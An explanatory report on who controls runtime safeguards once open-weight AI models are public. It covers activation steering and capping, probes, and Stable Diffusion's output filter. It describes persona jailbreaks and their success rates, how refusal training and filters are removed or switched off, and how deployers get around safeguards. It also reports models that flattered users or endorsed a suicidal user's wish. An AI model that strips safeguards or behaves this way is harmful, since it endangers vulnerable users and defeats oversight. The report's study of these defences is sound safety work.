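# Who applies inference-time safety interventions once model weights are public

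## Runtime safeguards and who controls them after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Some protections against harmful use are built into the weights. Others, called runtime safeguards, act only during inference, when the trained model is used to produce output, and only if whoever runs the model also runs them. They include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and code that monitors or alters its internal computation.

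While a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it controls all the runtime safeguards. After it publishes the weights, it still decides which safeguards run on its own service, but it has no control over those on copies that others run. Very different kinds of developers now publish weights, including Moonshot AI in Beijing (the Kimi models), Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai (the GLM models), DeepSeek, Amazon (the Ergo model), and OpenAI, which has released gpt-oss-120b but keeps its best models closed.

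### One request on two machines

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example because for eleven days the public could use it only through the company. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October 2026. Two days later, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) noted that the model was available in Moonshot's apps and through its API (the interface that lets other firms' programs send requests), and that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the weights came out that day.

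Suppose a user asks in late October for a working attack on a particular piece of software. A fully guarded service would handle the request roughly as follows, though Moonshot's may have had fewer safeguards.

The request arrives under an account, so the developer can connect it with the customer's earlier requests. A companion classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model, checks the prompt and can block it. If the prompt passes, the main model turns the text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, produces a word or part of a word, and repeats the computation for the next one. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. An activation-level safeguard is code inside this computation that checks the activations for a pattern that tends to accompany, say, attack planning, or shifts them to move the output away from that pattern.

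Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so the same computation that produces an answer can also produce a refusal, without a separate program. If the model does answer, a second classifier can check the answer before the user sees it, and the developer can keep a log for its staff to search later.

After 4 November, a stranger downloads the weights, loads them into serving software (the program that runs inference, such as vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama), and types the same request. There is no account and no log that anyone else can read. No classifier checks the prompt or the answer, and no extra code reads or changes the activations. Of the safeguards described in the previous two paragraphs, only the trained-in refusal remains. The stranger did not have to remove the others, because they were programs on someone else's machines and are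 not part of the weights file.

Some developers publish a classifier alongside their model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, classes such tools separately from defences that belong to the model itself. Anyone who runs the model can trivially disable these tools, but AISI still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that other developers can build into products.

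Government testing shows that system-level safeguards can be separated from the model. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran American closed models with these safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions keep the safeguards on. Only the developer can offer a closed model without them, whereas everyone who downloads an open-weight model starts without them.

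A developer that controls a model's safeguards may still use them poorly. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, went through the same joint assessment before Moonshot's planned date for publishing its weights, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

### What stays in the weights

Refusal is one of several protections contained in the released weights, and probably the weakest, because a model that refuses still has the underlying ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Every downloaded copy includes that reduction, so the model is less capable of offensive cyber work whoever runs it.

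How long either kind of protection lasts depends on how much work it takes to undo. Refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone who holds the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who host it themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well these resist prompts. A good score on resistance to prompts is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in a copy downloaded by someone willing to modify it.

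In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that leaving harmful material out of the training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining as defences that developers add after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run it served, although it also removed many harmless documents.

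Filtering has had uneven results. Casper and colleagues think the evidence favours filters that remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. Filtering does not give durable protection when the target is a disposition, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering for open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

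### The parties

Several people or firms may stand between the developer and the person who types a request, and each controls something different.

The developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and decides whether to publish the weights and what to publish with them. It makes the publishing decision largely by its own criteria. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

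A modifier makes a derivative of the weights by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging, editing or compressing them. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as improving a model's legal Italian, can weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the changes that bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe before. Other modifiers remove refusals on purpose and share the result as an uncensored model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

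Hugging Face is the best-known repository that stores and distributes model files. Repositories can label a model, restrict who downloads it, or delete it. They can count downloads but cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines.

A host runs open-weight models for paying customers. It has the accounts, prompts, answers and serving software, so it is in nearly the same position as the developer of a closed model. It can run every kind of runtime safeguard described above.

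An application builder makes the product that people see, such as a tutoring app or a companion chatbot, and often rents the model from a host. It knows its users and can filter the text going into and out of the model, but it cannot access the activations unless the host provides access. Activation-level safeguards are therefore harder to spread than classifiers, which an application builder can add without the host's help.

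A self-hoster runs a downloaded model on machines it controls. It may be a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site, or one person with a good graphics card. The self-hoster has complete control over the model, including its runtime safeguards, and usually nobody else can see how it uses that control.

One firm can hold several of these roles. In October, Moonshot was both the developer and the host of K3.1 Pro. A bank that builds an internal assistant on a downloaded model is both a self-hoster and an application builder. "Deployer" covers anyone who puts a model into use, whether on a host's service or on their own machines. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight supply chains often involve many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable when something goes wrong.

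### What a developer gives up at release

Making a model's weights public removes the safeguards that depend on controlling access to it. AISI describes these options as permanently lost: monitoring, classifiers, banning users, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, and withdrawing the model.

Monitoring matters because misuse is often visible only across many requests. For example, four hundred questions about a network tool from one account over a weekend may suggest misuse, even though any one of them would look like homework. A provider can then ban the account, but people who host the model themselves don't have an account to ban.

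Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that developers can no longer impose fixes or withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each deployer would decide whether to switch. A developer can also take the files down. According to AISI's 2025 overview, this slows the spread, and a safer replacement may make a bad model obsolete sooner, but existing copies keep working.

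A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control over the runtime safeguards on copies that others run. That control passes to whoever runs each copy, though they may not want it or know they have it. A company that hosts the model, for example, can monitor its own customers, ban them, install a better classifier at any time, or stop offering the model.

Irreversibility also has advantages. AISI counts among the benefits of open weights that a provider cannot change or retire a model someone depends on, and that users can run it without sending any data back. Both would matter to the hospital above. A developer that wants to offer these benefits has to check the model before releasing the weights. For this reason, the American AI company Thinking Machines argues in its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* for preparing the surrounding ecosystem as well as the model,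 including through staged releases. The time available for outside testing can be short. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days before that deadline for Moonshot to change the weights in response to any findings.

### How far open models trail closed ones

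How much the loss of these powers matters depends on what the models can do. AISI's latest estimate, from July 2026, is that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measures this lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

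AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The short tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones that require ten years of experience in the field, and GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months earlier. One of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

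Other estimates are similar. In autumn 2026, Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The gap in general ability looks narrower. Raschka compared scores on a broad index and found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models from 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo matched those from 177 days earlier. The general figure is a poor guide to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because Moonshot deliberately reduced it.

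The best closed models have improved a lot since AISI's July comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. For these tests, AISI disabled the cyber safeguards that are active in the public versions. If a lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would reach that level in the first half of 2027, and people would download it without those safeguards. AISI cautions that its July figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. Still, an open model has already repeated one of them. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Zhipu, judged that GLM-5.3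 could build complete exploits on its own five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so.

### A yardstick for ordinary use

Most people who use an open-weight model do so through an app, and the app's builder and host choose the safeguards. Some of these users still make harmful requests. For example, a person in crisis may ask about suicide methods, or a bored teenager may ask for something dangerous to see what happens. For this kind of use, it makes sense to measure a safeguard by the share of harmful requests it stops across all deployments.

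Divide use into channels, such as hosts and self-hosters. For each channel, multiply four shares:

- the channel's share of all use;
- the share of that use whose deployers adopt the safeguard;
- the share of adopting use where deployers keep it on;
- the share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches where it is running.

The protection of ordinary use is the sum over all channels. The second and third shares are based on the amount of use, not the number of deployers, so one large host counts for more than a thousand hobbyists.

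The numbers in this example are invented.

| Channel | Share of use | Adopt | Keep | Caught | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.389 |
| Self-hosters | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Total | | | | | 0.407 |

A safeguard that catches 90% of harmful requests in laboratory tests stops about 41% of them in actual use, nearly all through hosts. If every host adopted the safeguard, the total would rise to about 50%. If self-hosters doubled their adoption from 10% to 20%, it would rise to about 42%. Each percentage point of adoption adds 0.49 points to the total among hosts and 0.18 among self-hosters, partly because hosts handle more of the use and partly because they are more likely to leave the safeguard on. A perfect classifier, with the other numbers unchanged, would raise the total only to 45%.

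The calculation leaves out trained-in refusal, which will block some of the remaining 59% of harmful requests. It also assumes that harmful requests are spread across channels in the same proportion as overall use. If self-hosters accounted for 40% of use but sent half of the harmful requests, the same safeguard would stop about 35% of them.

### Determined misuse

That last assumption does not hold for people who intend harm and are willing to work for it, because they look for the channel with the least protection and use it. A policymaker can therefore learn very little about them from an average over channels.

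In the invented example, the average rises by about ten points if every host adopts the safeguard. This does not affect someone who already runs an unguarded copy at home. The safeguard does stop 4.5% of harmful requests among self-hosters, but only from those who chose to install it.

For determined misusers, the useful measure is the least money, skill, time and risk of exposure it takes to get an unguarded answer of the quality they need, through any channel. Casper and colleagues reason in this way about protections in the weights. Anyone can undo these protections with enough fine-tuning, so a defence can at most make the work "sufficiently onerous". This measure also allows for degrees of determination, since a hurdle that a criminal group clears in a day may stop a lone amateur.

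The two measures can rank the same policy differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an account with a careless host costs $50, while running the model unguarded on rented machines takes $5,000 and a week of work. Raising adoption among hosts from 80% to 99% protects a good deal more ordinary use but leaves the misuser's cost at $50, because one careless host is enough. Getting the last 1% of hosts to adopt safeguards barely changes the average protection but raises the misuser's cost to $5,000. Removing a dangerous ability from the weights before release, as Moonshot tried to do, does not increase the share of requests that runtime safeguards catch, but it can raise the misuser's cost in every channel.

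Using an open-weight model costs little if a host will serve the request. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised rates, against roughly $85 with the closed models it compared. Self-hosting the largest models takes far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Someone who wants to misuse that model has to buy or rent a cluster of specialised machines, or find a host that does not check requests for misuse.

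## Activation capping and conditional steering on open models

Researchers have developed two activation-level safeguards on open-weight models and published the code. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that makes models refuse when their activations resemble those that harmful prompts produce. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activation capping to keep chatbots from drifting too far from their usual character. A deployer can use either one without the model developer's permission, but needs several things that don't come with the weights.

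### From contrasting examples to a direction

Llama 2 Chat 13B, one of the models in Lee and colleagues' study, has 40 layers, and its activations at each layer form a list of 5,120 numbers. A direction, v, is another list of the same length. Adding v to the list at one layer, h, moves the activations in that direction.

Suppose a layer's activations consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (4, 1) when the model refused a request and (1, 1) when it complied. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 0), so moving along v increases the number that distinguishes refusals and leaves the other unchanged. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes this method for real activations. Lee and colleagues used a variant, combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me") to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. They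 recorded the activations over these openings and, at each layer, took the direction along which the two sets differed most.

Activation steering adds the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + a v

The number *a* sets the steering strength. The output becomes incoherent if *a* is too large and doesn't change if *a* is too small. The basic method also steers every prompt, including harmless ones, so when Lee and colleagues added a refusal direction to a small Qwen model, it declined to name two countries that use the euro.

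### Steering on a condition

Their solution was to store another direction, c, which indicates whether the prompt is harmful. They computed it from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. The software compares h with c and steers only if the similarity, s, passes a threshold θ:

h′ = h + a v if s(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

The measure s is the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c. It is near 0 when h is nearly perpendicular to c and near 1 when the two are nearly parallel. At some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the deployer also has to know which side of the threshold should trigger steering. For Hermes 2 Pro, a derivative of Llama 3, the check ran at layer 7 and steering began when the similarity fell below 0.048.

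Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to find the directions. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

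For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering. Conditional steering therefore brought models with weak refusals to about the level of one with strong refusals, while adding one or two mistaken refusals per hundred harmless prompts.

Some deployers would probably see higher false-alarm rates than these, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. Legitimate requests that look harmful are harder to distinguish from harmful ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that safety-tuned models tend to refuse too much in security work such as system hardening and malware analysis, where a wrong refusal can have serious consequences.

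A 2026 successor, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a similar method, conditional refusal steering, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The method cut the success rate of one common type of jailbreak from 96.3% to 4.0%, on 300 harmful prompts per condition. The size of the drop depends somewhat on the judge. With ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, as the judge, the rate fell from 78.0% to 2.0%. On Falcon-Mamba, the safeguard never triggered on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy stayed at 47.8%. This is an easy test for false alarms, though, because exam questions look very little like attacks.

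### Probes

The check in conditional steering is a simple detector. A probe is a more general one, which reads activations and leaves them unchanged. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

With h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training on labelled examples sets the weights so that p is high for certain prompts, for example those about making weapons. The deployer then decides how high p must be before the software blocks the answer or alerts someone.

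A probe takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed h to write its answer, while a companion classifier has to process the whole text again.

### Capping

Lee and colleagues tested conditional steering on single harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues were also interested in conversations that go wrong gradually. They wrote prompts that made a model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged which answers were fully in character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the mean of these averages from the model's mean activations when it answered as itself. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further the activations lie along it, the more the model behaves like a standard helpful assistant.

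In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the model's own nature. In one of these discussions, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Capping sets a floor, t, under the position along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − t, 0)

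Here v has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, meaning how far h extends in that direction. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, then 2 − 5 = −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times v means adding 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Ordinary steering with a = 3 would add 3v in both cases, giving projections of 5 and 10.

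Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which included both ordinary and role-played answers. They report that the average ordinary answer lies roughly there. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Assistant Axis*, calls capping a "light-touch" method that leaves most behaviour alone. But if the average ordinary answer is close to the floor, capping probably adjusts a good share of ordinary answers, though most only slightly.

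### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without protection, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The same kinds of questions without the persona produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tried capping on Qwen and Llama and report that it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance. Anthropic gives the cut as roughly 50%. Across the range of starting rates, about 26% to 44% of the jailbreaks would still work after cuts of this size. The result may slightly overstate the benefit, since Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and floors on these tests and reported the best.

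The researchers measured capping's effect on performance using samples from four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing or role-play, where one would expect capping to hurt performance because it holds the model near its default character. A company that sells companion characters or interactive fiction therefore has a reason to leave capping off, and its users may be among those most exposed to the drift that capping prevents.

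The evidence for long conversations is a handful of case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on. With capping, Llama responded to the suicidal user's messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen, which had promised an isolated user exclusive companionship, instead suggested contact with other people. These conversations are persuasive illustrations, but they don't measure how often capping has this effect.

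Lu and colleagues did not test any frontier models, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word) or reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering). Qwen has a reasoning mode, but they switched it off.

The follow-up paper *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) found a problem with using capping outside English. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The model's normal state was above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping with the English settings would change the model's activations even when it was behaving normally, and would change them most in the languages with the least text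 online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect answer quality.

The direction itself transferred better across languages. In tests of a persona jailbreak in nine languages, steering toward the Assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. A deployer with customers in many languages might therefore keep the English direction but would need to recalculate the floors.

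### What a deployer needs besides the weights

To run either safeguard, a deployer needs the following.

| | Conditional steering | Capping |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | A refusal direction for each steered layer, and a condition direction | The Assistant Axis at each capped layer |
| Layers | Where to check and where to steer | 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B; 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B |
| Settings | Strength, threshold, and which side of it triggers steering | A floor for each layer |
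| Code | A check and an addition during inference | A projection and a correction during inference |

A steering direction for every layer of Llama 2 Chat 13B comes to about 205,000 numbers, compared with 13 billion in the model itself, so a developer could easily include the directions in the same download as the weights. But they would have no effect until someone loaded them into software that could apply them.

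Producing the files for a new model takes more work. The code repository for capping, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, has ready-made settings for only two models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For any other model, a deployer has to generate and score the role-played answers and compute the axis. The repository's recommendation is to turn reasoning off, which is awkward for anyone whose product depends on reasoning.

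Computing the axis may take less computation than the original study suggests. Yoo and colleagues used only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Choosing the layers and floors takes more work because the model must be run repeatedly on harmful prompts and ordinary tasks. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes steering as highly sensitive to the chosen strength, and the usual search for a good value as exhaustive and resource-intensive. Working with smaller models in 2024, Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour.

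### Support in serving software

The published capping code wraps around Transformers, a Hugging Face library that makes it easy to intervene in a model's computation. Transformers is slow for serving customers. *vLLM-Lens*, an account of a tool from AISI, reports that Transformers is around ten times slower than vLLM.

vLLM gets part of its speed by giving up that flexibility. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain that the standard package doesn't let operators modify activations, which rules out most steering methods. It did gain a built-in way to read them in March 2026. According to vLLM's *Extract hidden states*, the operator has to configure this feature when starting the software. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes how it saves activations from chosen layers to files, for purposes such as training other models and offline analysis. A host could run a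 probe over the files afterwards, but it could not use them to cap a model's activations while it was answering.

Plug-ins fill the gap, but an operator has to install them separately. Ko and colleagues at IBM released version 1 of vLLM Hook on 4 November 2026. It reads a configuration file that names the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector, and it can steer a model as it serves live requests, with what they describe as a small slowdown. Its examples include probes that flag risky actions by AI agents. Its steering example aims to improve instruction following, so a deployer that wants capping would have to supply the settings and possibly some of the code. IBM's repository for the plug-in had 154 stars (users' bookmarks) in August, which is low for a tool that any vLLM operator could install, though stars measure interest rather than use.

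AISI's plug-in works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens* reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. In a separate test on a 30-billion-parameter model, reading one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower. Steering itself can require very few computing resources. The method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) took about 15 minutes to prepare and needed no extra graphics memory during inference.

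The choice of inference software can affect results as well as speed. In one of their experiments, Lu and colleagues ran capping on vLLM instead of Transformers, and scores on their evaluations were consistently 2–3% worse. To save time, vLLM stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation, but it sometimes has to recompute them. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, with the hooks used in that study, the recomputation left out the steering. A safeguard that failed this way would produce no error message, so the operator would have to check for the failure to find it.

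A deployer also has to decide who controls the plug-in. *vLLM-Lens* applies steering when a request specifies it, and vLLM Hook lets individual requests override the configuration. This is convenient for research, but a host using steering as a safeguard would need to fix the settings on its own side so that customers couldn't omit or override them.

Hosts that let customers steer models for other purposes also risk making those models less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) finds that steering for harmless reasons can weaken a model's refusals, apparently by changing the first few words of the answer, which in effect determine whether it refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour it targeted. A host would have to test its safeguard together with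 any steering its customers add.

### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many deployers run a derivative rather than the original model, so it matters whether a set of vectors still works after someone has changed the weights. There is little direct evidence. Lee and colleagues tested two derivatives of Llama 3 but computed new vectors for each, so their results don't show whether one model's vectors would have worked on the other.

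Some indirect evidence suggests that steering directions can still work after a model is fine-tuned. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions, which had not yet had any chat training. The base models' text shifted toward helpful roles such as therapist and consultant. If a direction keeps much of its meaning across all of chat training, it will probably still work after a light fine-tune. Another method, InferAligner, which *TERM* (2026) includes in its comparisons, extracts safety vectors from a well-aligned model and applies them to a different one.

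Thresholds look more fragile because a floor is a specific number, and a fine-tune that shifts the model's normal activations even a little will leave that floor too high or too low. Yoo and colleagues saw this in a single unmodified model when only the language changed. Fine-tuning on legal Italian, for instance, would change both the model's weights and the language of most of its conversations.

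Compression usually stores each weight with less precision. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* computed its steering settings and ran its method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B compressed to four bits per weight. This shows that a deployer can steer a compressed model, but not whether settings computed on the full-size model would work on it.

A bad match is also easy to miss. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of layers or the length of h, so the old vectors still load and the software runs normally even if they no longer work. To find out, the deployer would have to test the derivative on harmful and harmless prompts, and ideally it would recalculate the thresholds too. A large host with a few popular models can manage this, but someone who downloads a fine-tune for a weekend project is unlikely to do it.

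### Probes at closed developers

Google and Anthropic have both published work on probes for their own closed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a Google team with adding probes to production deployments of Gemini. Anthropic's research shows why a company might want probes. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which were companion classifiers, added 23.7% to the compute used for inference and increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

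*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations across all its layers. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe and a small classifier together could resist attacks better than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. This is partly because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one often catches what the other misses.

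The developer of a closed model has to train such a probe only once per version and can then run it on all traffic. With open-weight models, every host would have to install the hooks, obtain or train a probe for each model it offers, and pay for testing.

Activation capping on open models has not reached production, a step Lu and colleagues describe as an open challenge. The most accessible public version is a research demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), where visitors can chat with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. One has capping, and the page describes the other as "the model that's publicly available, with no activation capping."

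## Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1: filters outside the weights

Filters simpler than activation capping have been in public use for years. They check a model's finished output and withhold it if it looks harmful. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with such a filter switched on in its reference code, the sample program for running the model. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and ran a filter on its own service. Neither filter was part of the weights, so other deployers had Stable Diffusion's filter only if their software included it, and they would have had to build their own version of DeepSeek's.

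### How the image checker worked

Stable Diffusion's reference code ran every picture through a safety checker before the user saw it. The developers had not documented the checker, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code what it did.

The checker relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a picture's embedding tends to lie close to the embeddings of phrases that describe it. The checker came with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold. It computed the new picture's embedding, e, measured its cosine similarity with each stored concept, cᵢ, and blacked out the picture if

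cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i from 1 to 17.

Three more embeddings represented "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. If a picture came close to one of these, the checker lowered the other 17 thresholds. For example, with invented numbers, a picture that scores 0.24 on a concept with a threshold of 0.25 would pass. If the picture also resembled a special care concept, the threshold might drop to 0.23, and the checker would black the picture out.

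Conditional steering uses a similar comparison but needs access to the model's activations. The image checker needed only the finished picture, so any program that handled the picture could run it.

All 17 of the checker's concepts concerned sex or nudity, and Rando and colleagues found that it let through violence and gore, including violence against children. It also did nothing to stop realistic pictures of real people. But it blocked some harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Boykis (2022) had a picture of dolphins blocked.

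Application builders could not easily find out about these gaps, because the developers had published the 17 concepts only as numbers. A company building a children's drawing app, for example, would have had no documentation showing that it needed a separate filter for violence. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they published only the numbers to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face contributor natolambert instead said the purpose was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

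The developers also added the checker to the code only three days before the public release, so the researchers with early access had almost no time to test it. Stability AI had announced the limited release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone 12 days later.

### The checker in other software

In text proposed for the model's Hugging Face page, natolambert wrote that the model was intended to be used with the checker, but this was only advice. The weights produced the same pictures whether or not the checker ran, and people soon wrote their own programs to run the weights.

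One popular interface, by a developer who goes by AUTOMATIC, offered the checker as a setting that was off by default. In December 2022 AUTOMATIC deleted the setting and its code, with the note "if you still want it, find it in the extensions section." The same change let extensions process pictures after the program had made them, so the checker could still run, but only if users knew it existed, found it and installed it. Most people using such an interface on their own computer were making pictures for themselves and had little reason to install something that would black out some of their results, occasionally by mistake.

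The Horde is a network in which volunteers use their graphics cards to generate pictures for strangers. According to dbzer0's *nsfw filter is back*, a new version of the volunteers' software restored the filter, so they no longer had a reason to stay on the old version. Some had apparently put off updating because they wanted to keep the filter, even though it takes up extra graphics memory. The network also began to log prompts likely to produce what dbzer0 called unethical images, and to flag the account and IP address behind them. It could do this because the requests passed through a shared service.

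With version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI built a protection into the weights. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company removed explicit images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was worried about child abuse material and wrote, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." The change made the model itself less able to produce the kind of image the checker looked for. Rando and colleagues had argued a month earlier that curating the training data would likely be much more effective than any filter on the output.

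Part of the community objected to the safer new version, and people who preferred the old one could keep using it. More than two years later, the older version 1.5 still had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

### Deepfake models

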